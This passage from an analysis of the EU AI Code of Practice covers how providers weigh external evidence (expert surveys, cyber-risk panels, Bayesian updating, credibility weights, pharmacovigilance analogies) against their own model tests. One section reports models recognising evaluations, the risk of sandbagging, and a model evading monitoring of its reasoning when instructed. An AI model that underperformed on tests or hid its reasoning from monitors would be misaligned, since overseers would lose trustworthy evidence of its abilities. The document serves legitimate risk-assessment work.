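Experts thus expected AI to take longer to pass a written test than it did, and to help more in practice than it did. Adding the same correction to every expert forecast would not fix both errors. The provider therefore needs to know whether experts are predicting a model's performance or its effect on people.

The later participants also gave a median of 0.3% for a severe human-caused outbreak in 2028, although AI had already passed the virology test. The panels and the exact definitions differed, but the lower figure is a reason to doubt the earlier 1.5%. The later participants also disagreed widely, with the middle half of their estimates running from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. When 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell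 to 0.2%, and the estimates moved closer together. Both the trial's results and seeing other people's forecasts may have contributed to that convergence.

### The June 2026 timelines survey

Expert surveys can also supplement statistical trends in estimating when capabilities will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a survey from April and May. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

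These distant dates are of little direct use to a provider, since a model can become dangerous in one field long before it outperforms professionals in all of them. The survey's short-term question is more relevant. Participants predicted the longest task horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any AI model would reach by the end of 2026. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the growth that participants expected over eight months had appeared within three weeks.

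Mythos was a single result with its own measurement error, but it would have justified asking the panel again before any planned reassessment date.

### A Delphi-style study of AI-enabled cyberattacks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) took an approach close to what the provider in the cyber case needs. They divided the risk into the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage from each successful attack. Multiplying the first two gives N. They built nine such models and held a human expert panel on one of them, which covered ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses.

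The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each saw descriptions of increasingly difficult hacking tasks and estimated how the risk would change if attackers had an AI able to solve them. The experts answered privately, discussed their reasons in an online workshop and answered again, following the IDEA protocol. The model required about 50 estimates from each expert, with reasons and ranges.

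The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100% while a number of attackers has no such limit. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the tasks became harder. This is a problem for the provider, which most needs experts to estimate N and to judge models stronger than any that attackers have used so far.

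Some answers may also have been mistakes. One expert gave a value that was a third of the figure for a world without AI, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. A facilitator should ask the experts about such answers before pooling them, since an expert might have had a real argument or misread the question.

Murray and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts. Its probability estimates differed from the human ones by less than 6% on average, but its estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. The human panel sometimes put the overall increase in risk at more than ten times the model's figure. The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the humans did, perhaps because five personas of one model share the same knowledge and blind spots. A provider could use simulated experts to find unclear questions before recruiting people,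 but should not count their agreement as five independent opinions.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The panel was small and covered only one type of attack. Even so, the exercise shows where the experts disagree, so a provider can look for incident data or commission interviews on those points.

Better panels will be difficult to assemble. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), based on a workshop, reports that few experts understand both AI development and the relevant risk, and that costs are high. Several providers could share a panel on questions that are not specific to one company's model, but they would then all share the panel's errors.

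### When affected people have useful evidence

The last method on Measure 3.1's list is participatory research, such as surveys and community consultations. Lay people can describe effects on their own lives that a benchmark would miss, though they are unlikely to know how often attackers will succeed against a power grid.

Consulting affected people is most useful for manipulation, mental health and fundamental rights. When providers list possible risks, the Code requires them to draw on examples that include public mental health, non-discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression. People who use chatbots for company can describe how their sleep, relationships or willingness to seek medical help have changed. Migrants and disabled people may notice that a system treats them worse than it treats others. Providers can use such accounts to decide what to measure next, although the accounts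 do not prove that the model caused the harm.

Manipulation is harder to study by asking affected people about their experiences, because they may not notice when it succeeds. If 5% of people reported that a chatbot had misled them about an election, many others might have been misled without knowing it. Researchers could get better evidence by testing participants' beliefs before and after a conversation with a chatbot, then explaining any deception and interviewing them about what persuaded them. They could also use surveys to find out which sources people trust and how often they ask AI for political advice.

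Surveys of the general population also include too few people from small groups to give precise estimates for them. In a representative sample of 1,000 adults, about 20 respondents will have a condition that affects 2% of people. For a proportion near half, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points for the whole sample but about 22 points for those 20 people. To learn about people with the condition, the provider has to recruit through clinics or patient organisations, or interview fewer people at greater length.

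In the cyber case, nurses and patients could help estimate severity. They know which treatments stop when computers fail, how long staff can work on paper, and who has no other hospital within reach.

### A survey that compared the public with experts

In a 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions about how AI would affect the United States over the next 20 years. The questions covered effects on people's ability to solve problems, make difficult decisions and form meaningful relationships, among other topics.

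| Expected effect of AI over 20 years | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive overall | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| People become better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| People become worse at forming relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

Experts were also more likely than the public to expect AI to make people better at making difficult decisions (58.3% compared with 36.9%), while 39% of the public expected it to make people worse at this.

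A provider could use these results to choose topics for further study. The public's doubts about decision-making, for instance, would justify interviews with people who already rely on chatbots for financial or medical decisions. Experts and the public agree about relationships, which is a reason to examine emotional dependence on AI.

The survey is weaker evidence about actual harm. Participants made predictions rather than reporting experiences, and the questions were about the United States, while the Code concerns risks in the EU. Because it was an opinion survey, participants also had no chance to question a developer or influence a release. A community consultation would need to allow both.

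### The charge of tokenism

Critics of corporate consultation argue that it can give affected people the appearance of influence without power. A company might choose friendly participants, hold the meeting after it has fixed the release date, and cite the meeting in its report as proof that it listened. Measure 3.1 does little to prevent this, since it gives participants no vote and no right to a reply.

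One answer is that Measure 3.1 is about gathering evidence. A consultation can improve a risk assessment even if participants have no veto, just as a patient's account can improve a diagnosis. This answer applies only if the evidence can still change the assessment. The provider should therefore consult people before it finalises its list of risks and its tests, let an outside organisation recruit and pay the participants, and ask them to check the written summary for mistakes. It should also record which suggestions it adopted and why it rejected the others.

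The Code requires providers to state in the Model Report whether input from external actors informed the decision to proceed. If a provider reports many consultations but none changed a risk scenario, a test or a safeguard, the AI Office has good reason to ask what purpose they served.

People who bear a risk may believe they should help decide whether it is acceptable. Consulting them can improve the evidence, but under the Code the provider still decides. A provider should not describe a consultation as consent, particularly when it has consulted a few dozen people about a model that will affect millions.

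## Weighing external evidence against the model's own test results

In the cyber case, the external evidence may conflict with the provider's own test results. Suppose the tests put the new model's task horizon at 8 hours, well below the tier that starts at 40 hours, while several similar models have done much better and some experts expect the new model to have reached that tier already. The Code requires the provider to consider both kinds of evidence but doesn't say how to weigh them. It also accepts a risk estimate as brief as "moderate", which would not show how the provider weighed the evidence.

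Food safety assessors, statisticians and banks have faced similar problems, and each of their methods suits a different part of the provider's assessment.

### The weight-of-evidence method

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) often has to combine very different kinds of study, such as animal experiments, laboratory tests and population surveys. *Guidance on the use of the weight of evidence approach* (Hardy, Benford and colleagues, 2017) describes how EFSA's assessors should do this. They first group similar types of evidence into lines of evidence, then weigh each line, and finally integrate the lines to determine how strongly the evidence supports each possible answer to the question.

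Assessors weigh evidence by its reliability, relevance and consistency. Reliability is the extent to which the information is correct, allowing for both bias and random error. Relevance is how much the information would contribute to the answer if it were fully reliable. Consistency is how compatible the different pieces or lines of evidence are. In the cyber case, the provider might judge reliability and relevance as follows.

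| Line of evidence | Reliability | Relevance to whether the model exceeds the tier |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own hacking tests | Good if testers brought out the model's full ability | High, although practice networks differ from real ones |
| Independent tests of similar models | Good if one organisation tested them all | Moderate, because the similarity is an assumption |
| Trend in the provider's earlier models | Moderate, because trends can break | Moderate |
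| Expert panel | Uncertain without a record of past accuracy | Moderate |
| Incident records | Patchy | Low, although they help to estimate the number of attackers |

Hardy and colleagues also distinguish standalone lines of evidence, which can each answer the question alone, from complementary lines, which can answer it only in combination. The provider's tests, the results of similar models and the trend forecast are standalone lines on whether the model exceeds the tier, so the provider has to weigh them against one another. Estimates of N, p₁ and p₀ are complementary. A reassuring test result cannot outweigh a police estimate of the number of attackers, because the two measure different things and the provider needs both for its calculation. The provider therefore has to weigh tests against external evidence less often than it may seem, but it does have to when assessing the model's capability,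 which is what the Code's tiers mainly measure.

According to Hardy and colleagues, different lines of evidence should in principle agree after adjusting for their reliability and relevance. A disagreement is therefore a reason to look for its cause before averaging the results. For example, the provider might find that testers gave the similar models better hacking tools than it gave its own. If it repeats its tests with those tools and the new model's horizon rises from 8 to 20 hours, it has corrected an error that averaging would only have reduced.

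The guidance allows methods of integrating evidence that range from professional judgment to formal statistics, so two careful teams could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. But every EFSA assessment must document which evidence the assessors considered, how they weighed it, and the range and probability of the possible answers. They should not reduce that range to a single answer unless they have agreed with the decision-makers on how much support is enough. A provider following this advice would report, for example, a 10% chance that the model exceeds the tier, whereas many would write only that the model is below it.

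### Bayesian updating in the cyber case

Bayes' theorem shows how far a test result should change a probability. In an invented example, the external evidence gives a 30% chance that the new model exceeds the cyber tier. The provider's tests miss 20% of the models that exceed it and raise a false alarm for 5% of those that don't. The tests place the new model below the tier.

Imagine 1,000 models in the same position. Of the 300 that exceed the tier, the tests miss 60. Of the 700 that do not, 665 get a clean result. There are therefore 725 clean results, and 60 of them are wrong, which is about 8%. As a formula,

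P(exceeds | clean) = (0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 0.083.

Now suppose that models behave differently during testing, so that the tests miss half of those above the tier. Then 150 of the 815 clean results would be wrong, and a clean result would lower the probability that a model is above the tier only to about 18%.

The table repeats the calculation for other starting points, and adds the result if the tests raise an alarm.

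| Chance before testing | After a clean result, 20% missed | After a clean result, 50% missed | After an alarm, 20% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 3% | 46% |
| 30% | 8% | 18% | 87% |
| 60% | 24% | 44% | 96% |

A provider that ignored the external evidence and assumed a 5% chance would end up at 1% instead of 8% after the same tests. A provider unsure of the miss rate could average the possible rates. With a 60% chance that the tests miss 20% and a 40% chance that they miss half, the average miss rate is 32%, and a clean result lowers the probability to about 13%.

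The calculation's reliability depends on its inputs. The initial 30% is a judgment, and the miss rate is probably the hardest input to estimate. A provider could estimate it by testing models known to be above the tier, including some instructed to hide their ability. Even if testers correctly identified ten out of ten such models, the true miss rate could be as high as about 26% at 95% confidence. The provider may also have no models above its highest tier, in which case it would have to run the test at a lower tier and assume that the miss rate is similar.

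### Why tests can miss a dangerous ability

Under-elicitation means failing to bring out a model's full ability. Testers may give the model too little computing time or poor tools, or count a refusal as an inability. The Code of Practice requires providers to minimise this risk and at least match the skill of the attackers in their scenarios. That is difficult because testers have a few weeks, while attackers can keep experimenting as long as they have access to the model.

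Ordinary mistakes also affect test results. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, 19 days later because it had run the test with the wrong settings.

Some errors make a model look more capable than it is. When GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI was concerned that the training data may have included the answers, a problem called contamination. It built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so contamination could not explain its whole advantage. OpenAI ran these tests with a special form of access, so the results also don't measure the product most customers use.

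Another problem is that models can recognise tests. Developers look for signs of this in a model's written reasoning, such as remarks that a task looks artificial. The trade news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found such remarks in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% from a version of GPT-5.5. This drop is hard to interpret because a model can recognise a test without writing that down, so the percentages are only minimums for how often each model recognised a test. According to its system card, GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

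The news site Transformer reports that, because GPT-6 Astra recognised tests more often, Apollo did not regard its low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence for or against its alignment, meaning whether it reliably acts as its developers intend. The problem seems to be growing. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) summarises OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. It showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, and in some tests was better at evading the monitoring of its reasoning.

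A larger test would not correct for a model behaving differently when it recognises a simulation. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol. With so many tasks, random error is probably small, but if the model recognised the simulation, all the results could be misleading in the same direction. A week after publishing the system card, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

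Most of this evidence concerns how models behave rather than what they can do. A model that recognises a hacking test may still try its best, and GPT-6 Astra's perfect score gives little reason to think it held back. Recognition makes a capability test unreliable only if the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag undetected when instructed to evade monitoring, but this does not show that it does so unprompted. In the cyber case, a 50% miss rate is therefore better treated as a possibility to plan for than as a measured fact. The provider has stronger grounds for assuming a high miss rate when it tests whether the model would attack outside systems on its own initiative.

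### Credibility weights for borrowed data

A provider might also want to borrow figures from other companies, for instance on how often their models contribute to serious incidents. Insurers have a similar problem with new customers who have made few claims. They use a credibility weight, Z, to combine the customer's own record with the experience of others:

estimate = Z × own figure + (1 − Z) × borrowed figure, where Z = n / (n + k).

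Here, n is the amount of one's own data, such as years of records, and k is the value of n at which both figures get equal weight. If companies are very alike, k is large because the experience of others is a good guide.

*The Quantification of Operational Risk using Internal Data, Relevant External Data* (Lambrigger, Shevchenko and Wüthrich, 2007) applies this reasoning to bank losses from causes such as fraud and system failures. It takes a starting estimate from industry data and updates it with the bank's own losses and the opinions of its experts. If the experts' opinions are too uncertain to be useful, the result reduces to the formula above. For a bank of standard size, k is the average loss rate in the industry divided by the variance of loss rates between banks.

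In their example, banks average 0.5 losses a year, and there is a two-thirds chance that a given bank's rate lies between 0.25 and 0.75. This makes k about 6.8 years. One simulated bank has a true rate of 0.6 but happened to have no losses in its first four years. From its own records alone, it would estimate its risk as zero. Giving those records a credibility weight of 37% (4 ÷ (4 + 6.8)) raises the estimate to 0.32. Adding one expert who puts the rate at 0.7 raises it to about 0.50, and even an expert who wrongly says 0.4 improves it to 0.38. After 15 years and ten losses, the bank's own data get 69% of the weight, and the estimate without an expert is 0.61. This is only one simulated history, but it shows that a few years without losses can make a bank's own records misleading.

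Before release, a provider has no record of how people misuse its new model. With n at zero, Z is also zero, and the estimate comes entirely from other models, including the provider's earlier ones. If the banking figures applied, a first year without incidents would get a weight of only 13% and lower the estimate from 0.5 to 0.44. The method also adjusts for volume, so a model with four times the standard amount of use would accumulate experience four times as fast, and a first year without incidents would get a weight of 37%.

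The same approach can combine estimates of a model's ability. Lambrigger and colleagues' formula for the size of losses weights each source by its precision, on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the provider's tests indicate a horizon of 8 hours, with a typical error of a factor of 2. Results from similar models suggest 32 hours and an expert suggests 16, each with a typical error of a factor of 4. The tests then get two-thirds of the weight, and the combined estimate is about 11 hours. If the provider decides that its tests also have a typical error of a factor of 4, all three sources get equal weight and the estimate rises to 16 hours. But under-elicitation biases test results downwards, so the provider should also raise the 8-hour figure if it has evidence that its testers missed some of the model's ability.

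The main difficulty with incident data is choosing k, since only a few companies develop frontier models and their incident records are incomplete. Banks had trouble even with better data. Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2009), in *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference*, warn that external losses are hard to use because companies handle different volumes, and that records of collapsed companies are usually missing. AI data could have a similar gap if developers stop publishing information about withdrawn models. Bühlmann, Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2009), in *A "Toy" Model for Operational Risk Quantification using Credibility Theory*, model rare, severe losses, which are closer to systemic risk. Lambrigger and colleagues caution that this model can be too sensitive to the expert opinions it uses to scale the estimates. With very few events, the result depends mostly on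 judgment, whichever formula the provider uses.

### Counting the same evidence twice

All of these methods go wrong if a provider counts sources based on the same finding as separate evidence. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial of novices has already prompted a METR commentary, a reanalysis of the participants' notebooks and revised forecasts from a panel. A provider could cite the trial and these three responses alongside a news report and a literature review, and seem to have six sources when it has one trial with 153 participants.

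Suppose a study's finding is three times as likely if the model exceeds the tier as if it does not. The provider should then triple its odds that the model exceeds the tier, which raises a probability of 10% to 25%. If it also counts a press report and a review that both describe the study as independent findings, it multiplies the odds by 27 and arrives at 75%. Counting a reassuring study three times would distort the estimate just as badly in the other direction.

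Expert panels have the same weakness because their members read the same papers. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, then n experts are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are worth fewer than two, and no number of experts is worth more than two. Lambrigger and colleagues make the same point about banks, where positive dependence between experts limits how much certainty a larger panel can provide.

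Their method also assumes that experts form their opinions without looking at the bank's own losses. If the provider shows a panel its test results and then combines the panel's estimate with those results, it counts the tests twice. The provider should ask the experts for their estimates first and then show them the results, so that they can help explain any disagreement.

Tests can also duplicate one another. In the Bayesian example, two independent clean results would lower the probability from 30% to about 2%. If the model recognises both as tests for the same reason, the second result leaves the probability at 8%. A different kind of evidence, such as an outside team's attempt to attack a realistic network with the model, may therefore be more useful than another benchmark.

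To avoid double counting, the provider can trace each claim to its original data and count those data only once. The provider can still use a commentary or reanalysis for any new information it adds, such as why participants in the laboratory trial failed.

### Selective citation and conflicts of interest

A provider can also distort the result by leaving evidence out. For example, three of five independent, equally good studies might each double the odds that the model exceeds the tier, while the other two each halve them. Together, the five studies would raise a 30% probability to 46%. A provider that cited only the two reassuring studies would get 10%, even if it cited both accurately.

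Hardy and colleagues guard against this by requiring assessors to identify the evidence they excluded. The Code is stricter about tests than about external evidence. It requires the Model Report to include all model evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, but does not expressly require a full list of external sources. A provider can easily keep such a list, with the reason for each exclusion, to make its conclusion more credible.

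Companies have a strong interest in finding that their models are safe enough to sell, so their claims of safety are weaker evidence than their admissions of risk. Suppose there is a 30% probability that a model exceeds the tier, and that the company would declare it below the tier 95% of the time if it were below and 80% of the time if it were not. That declaration lowers the probability only to 27%. If the company instead admits that the model exceeds the tier, which it would do 20% of the time if this were true and 5% of the time if it were false, the probability rises to 63%. On this reasoning, OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor deserves more weight than its statement that the model was better aligned.

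External sources have conflicts of interest too. A security firm can sell more services if AI attacks look serious, a rival developer may hope that regulators will delay the provider's release, and developers of open-weight models have reason to play down the danger of models that anyone can download. The provider should ask what each source stood to gain, including the sources it agrees with.

### The argument for letting direct tests dominate

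Tests concern the model the provider is about to release, whereas most external evidence concerns other models, older models or the world in general. Forecasts of AI progress and expert panels have been wrong in both directions. The Code also requires tests to be reproducible, so others can check them more easily than a judgment about whether two models are similar.

If poor results from rivals' models could override a provider's own tests, providers would also have less incentive to spend money on making their models safer, because they would get little credit for it. Credibility theory partly supports favoring a provider's own results, because the weight it gives to one's own data approaches 100% as those data accumulate.

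However, a test result should get this weight only on the question the test measured. Even on that question, more data reduces random error but not a bias that all the tests share. Direct tests should therefore usually count most in judging whether the model exceeds its tier, provided the company can show that they rarely miss a model that does. A company that has never measured its tests' miss rate has a much weaker case for relying on them.

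### Whether external evidence should raise an estimate more easily than lower it

An opposing view is that external evidence should raise a risk estimate easily but lower it only with difficulty. A documented intrusion is strong evidence that a harm is possible, whereas much of the reassuring external evidence is only an absence of reported attacks. The provider also chooses which evidence to cite, and it has a financial interest in citing reassuring evidence. Underestimating a systemic risk may also do far more damage than overestimating it.

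The Code gives this view some support. Recital (g) invokes the precautionary principle, and the conditions for treating a model as "similarly safe or safer" are asymmetric. A model can fail to qualify because of worrying external evidence even if its benchmark scores are no higher than the reference model's, but reassuring external evidence cannot make a model qualify if its scores show a material increase in risk.

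The objection is that a deliberately lopsided estimate is wrong on average. In the example with 1,000 models, the estimated probability of exceeding the tier is about 8% for the 725 models with a clean result and 87% for the 275 that raise an alarm. The average is still 30%, which matches the 300 models that exceed the tier. If the provider refused to lower its estimate after clean results, the average would be about 46%, and the provider would expect over 150 more models to exceed the tier than do. Caution also compounds, so an assessor who doubles each of five factors "to be safe" makes the final risk estimate 32 times as high. Hospitals and other defenders could then lose access to a useful tool because of an error that nobody intended.

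Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time and treats unchanged alignment scores as a sign that developers are falling behind. This may well be correct, but anyone who reasons this way should decide in advance which result would be reassuring, because otherwise any result can be taken as a reason for more alarm.

The most defensible compromise is to keep the probability estimate as accurate as possible and apply the precaution when deciding how to act on it. Suppose that releasing a model that exceeds the tier without extra safeguards would be nine times as bad as adding safeguards to one that doesn't need them. The provider should then add the safeguards whenever the probability is above 10%, because the expected harms are equal at 10% (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). This rule is cautious but still allows good evidence to lower the estimate.

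There is also a good case for holding reassuring external evidence to a higher standard, because it is often weak. Before dismissing an alarming test result, the provider should be able to explain exactly why it is wrong, and should preferably run a better test to confirm the explanation. OpenAI did this when it suspected that contamination had inflated GPT-6 Astra's score. Observing generally that similar models have caused little trouble so far would not be enough.

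### Applying the result to the safety margin

The safety margin in Measure 4.1 has to allow for under-elicitation, and the Bayesian calculation is one way to decide whether a model passes with that allowance. With a 10% limit on the new model's probability of exceeding the tier, the model passes if the tests miss no more than about 25% of cases where a model exceeds the tier. The probability is 8% if they miss 20% of these cases and 18% if they miss half.

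The provider can use this to work out how good its tests need to be. In a trial on models known to have reached the tier, identifying ten out of ten is not quite enough to show at 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 25%, but eleven out of eleven is. If external evidence had put the initial chance at 60%, the tests could miss only about 7% of such models, and the provider would need to identify more than 40 without a mistake to show this. A provider that cannot show a low enough miss rate should treat the model as if it had reached the tier, or add the safeguards for that tier before release.

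The provider should avoid allowing for the same uncertainty twice. Hardy and colleagues advise that assessors need not reanalyse an uncertainty they have already dealt with when weighing the evidence. If the miss rate includes the effect of poor elicitation, the provider need not also double the measured task horizon to account for it. It still needs a separate allowance for factors the calculation leaves out, such as better tools that appear after release and safeguards that attackers learn to bypass.

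## Similar duties in medicines, environmental and banking regulation

Long before the Code, European law required some firms to look for evidence of risk outside their own tests. Drug companies have to search the medical literature for reports of side effects. Developers of motorways and power stations have to study a project's surroundings before they build. Until recently, banks that used their own models to calculate certain risks had to take account of losses at other banks.

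| Question | Medicines | Environmental assessment | Banking, under the former rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outside evidence must the firm gather? | Reports of suspected side effects and published research | Current knowledge about the site and the project's likely effects | Other banks' losses and expert scenarios |
| How precisely does the law specify the search? | Very precisely, down to a weekly literature search | It lists what the report must contain but not how to search | It made the inputs compulsory but let the bank weight them |
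| Who else gathers evidence? | Regulators, doctors and patients | Public authorities, residents and campaign groups | Associations that pool loss data |
| Who checks the work? | Inspectors | The permitting authority, the public and the courts | Supervisors, who had to approve each model |

### The weekly literature search for medicines

Clinical trials are too small to reveal rare side effects. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular reaction, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on its frequency at about 1 in 1,000. A reaction that affects 1 patient in 10,000 could easily go unnoticed until the medicine is on sale. Directive 2001/83/EC therefore requires the company that holds a medicine's marketing authorisation to run a pharmacovigilance system, which collects and evaluates safety information for as long as the authorisation lasts. Under Article 104, the company must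 evaluate all the information scientifically, consider ways to reduce the risk and act where necessary.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) details how to carry out this general duty in its *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)*. EMA expects companies to search widely used databases such as Medline and Embase systematically at least once a week. They also need procedures for following local journals in every country where the medicine is authorised. EMA has since revised this guidance, but the *Summary of Pharmacovigilance System* from Pharma Deutschland, a German industry association, still describes a weekly duty.

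Companies must regularly screen websites they own or control, but for other websites and the press they only have to deal with reports that come to their attention. A report qualifies for submission if it has an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. A comparable minimum for AI incidents might be an identifiable source, an affected person or organisation, an exact model version, and a harm or near miss. Many entries in the public AI incident collections would not meet this minimum because they don't give the exact model version.

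A fixed weekly search is easier to prescribe for medicines than for AI because a medicine has a standard name. A company that sells ibuprofen can search for "ibuprofen" every week for decades. Studies relevant to a new AI model may never mention it. They may also use different terms for the same kind of hacking and concern models that are no longer on sale. An AI provider could still run its recorded search terms every week. It would then learn of an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion within days of the first announcement, but might learn of it months later if it searched only before each release.

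### Central searches by the regulator

When many companies sell the same substance, they would otherwise all read the same articles and report the same cases, so EMA does part of the work itself. According to EMA's *Medical literature monitoring*, the service covers more than 300 groups of active substances and 100 groups of herbal substances, chosen because many companies sell medicines containing them. EMA publishes the list and sends the companies the cases it finds. The companies no longer have to search the literature that EMA covers for those substances, but they remain responsible for all other literature and substances. According to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the service created over 58,000 case records in its first ten years.

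This arrangement would suit the parts of Measure 3.1 that are the same for every provider. The AI Office, or an institute working for it, could search the literature on AI-assisted hacking each week and publish a list of the sources it covers. Providers would then concentrate on questions specific to their own models. The list matters as much as the search because providers can use it to see exactly which work they can leave out.

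### The EudraVigilance database

Drug companies and national authorities send reports of suspected side effects to EudraVigilance, a database that EMA runs for the EU. By the end of 2025, it held 31.3 million reports on 17.9 million cases, because a case can have several follow-up reports.

Merging these reports depends on common identifiers. Companies have entered more than 1.4 million medicinal products in a central dictionary, with details such as the active ingredient, strength and authorisation number. In 2025, EMA still had to recode 84,358 medicine and substance terms and examined 202,820 pairs of possible duplicates. The AI incident collections have no comparable dictionary.

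Identifying the product involved could in principle be easier for AI models that run on a provider's own servers than for medicines. A provider with adequate logs can often establish which model version answered a request, while a doctor may not know which manufacturer's tablets a patient took. Identification would usually be harder for downloaded models, which people can modify and rename.

### The proportional reporting ratio

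EudraVigilance cannot show how often a reaction occurs, because it does not record everyone who took a medicine without trouble. Analysts can still check whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports on one medicine. One measure of this is the proportional reporting ratio. In an invented example, the database contains these reports:

| | Liver injury | Other reactions | All reports |
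|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine X | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| All other medicines | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Liver injury accounts for 10% of the reports on medicine X and 1% of those on all other medicines, so

PRR = (20 / 200) / (1,000 / 100,000) = 10.

The 95% range, which allows for chance, is about 6.6 to 15. Under a common rule that Evans, Waller and Davis proposed in 2001, a medicine-reaction pair deserves attention if there are at least three cases, the ratio is at least 2 and the chi-squared value is at least 4. Medicine X meets all three conditions.

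A ratio of 10 is only a "signal", meaning information about a possible side effect that needs further investigation. It doesn't mean that medicine X makes liver injury ten times as likely, because doctors may prescribe the medicine mainly to people who already have liver disease.

Unlike a simple count, the ratio is not distorted by uniform under-reporting. If doctors report only one in twenty of medicine X's side effects, whatever their type, liver reports and total reports shrink in the same proportion, and the ratio stays at 10. But the ratio changes if some side effects become more likely to be reported than others. If a newspaper story about medicine X and liver damage triples the liver reports to 60, the ratio rises to 25, although the medicine is no more dangerous than before.

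Reports about one medicine can also hide a signal about another, an effect called masking. If medicine Y receives 4,000 reports of liver injury, liver injury rises to 4.8% of the reports on all medicines other than X, and the ratio for X falls to about 2.1. EMA and national experts have examined whether the very large number of reports about COVID-19 had this effect.

Analysts could apply the same calculation to AI incidents. Suppose 8 of 40 reports about one model (20%) concern unauthorised access to outside systems, compared with 80 of 1,600 reports about other models (5%). The ratio is 4. But if the 8 reports describe two events, with four entries each, the first share becomes 2 of 34, or 5.9%, and the ratio falls to about 1.2. The duplicate entries on the Hugging Face intrusion show that such an error is quite possible. AI incident data would need reliable model names and careful removal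 of duplicates before the ratio could be useful.

### How many side effects go unreported

Researchers have tried to measure under-reporting of adverse drug reactions by comparing reports with hospital records or other independent counts. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a systematic review by Hazell and colleagues that found under-reporting rates as high as 94%. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* cites a 2006 estimate that only 5% to 10% of reactions reach the reporting databases, and adds that the share can differ between medicines and between serious and minor reactions.

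Even severe reactions to medicines may go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening reaction in which large areas of skin detach, so doctors are unlikely to overlook it. Yet in a Canadian study, the national monitoring programme had received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes. The rate was much higher at one Australian centre, where 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report. If a database contained 20 reports of such reactions, the Australian rate would imply about 28 cases and the Canadian rate 500.

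AI incident researchers therefore cannot simply borrow a correction factor from medicine. Even with well-established reporting systems, reporting rates for similar reactions can differ more than tenfold between hospitals and countries. Researchers can still use the medical studies' method of finding an independent record of events and counting how many reached the database. For AI-assisted intrusions, a national cybersecurity agency could investigate a random sample of hospital attacks for signs of AI use, then check how many of the AI-assisted attacks appear in the incident collections.

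Active searching also finds cases that voluntary reporting misses. *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations* describes a study at four Swiss hospitals in which researchers used diagnosis codes to select the records of patients who might have been hospitalized because of a medicine. They typically needed one minute to rule out a record and eight to check and report a confirmed case. Reporting of serious reactions rose substantially. AI providers can similarly search their own logs and test transcripts, as Anthropic did after the Hugging Face intrusion.

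The number of reports can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. The German study attributes much of the growth in EudraVigilance reports to patients and their relatives reporting non-serious reactions after the law changed in 2012. Similarly, a jump in AI incident reports after a new reporting duty may not mean that AI has become less safe.

### What EMA finds in the evidence

EMA reviewed 1,201 potential signals in 2025. Of these, 68% came from screening EudraVigilance, 27% from the scientific literature, and most of the rest from other regulators. EMA closed 894 without validating them and sent 33 to its expert safety committee. The committee, which also receives signals from national authorities, assessed 60 signals that year and recommended changes to the product information for 26 of them.

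The literature search still adds a good deal, even with a database of over 31 million reports. A provider with access to an equally good AI incident database would probably still need a literature review.

A second search of the same database added much less. From February 2018, companies selling certain medicines had to monitor EudraVigilance themselves and notify the authorities of any signals they had validated. By December 2025, they had sent 61 notifications, of which the authorities considered 13 valid and eventually confirmed one. The European Commission abolished the separate notifications in 2025.

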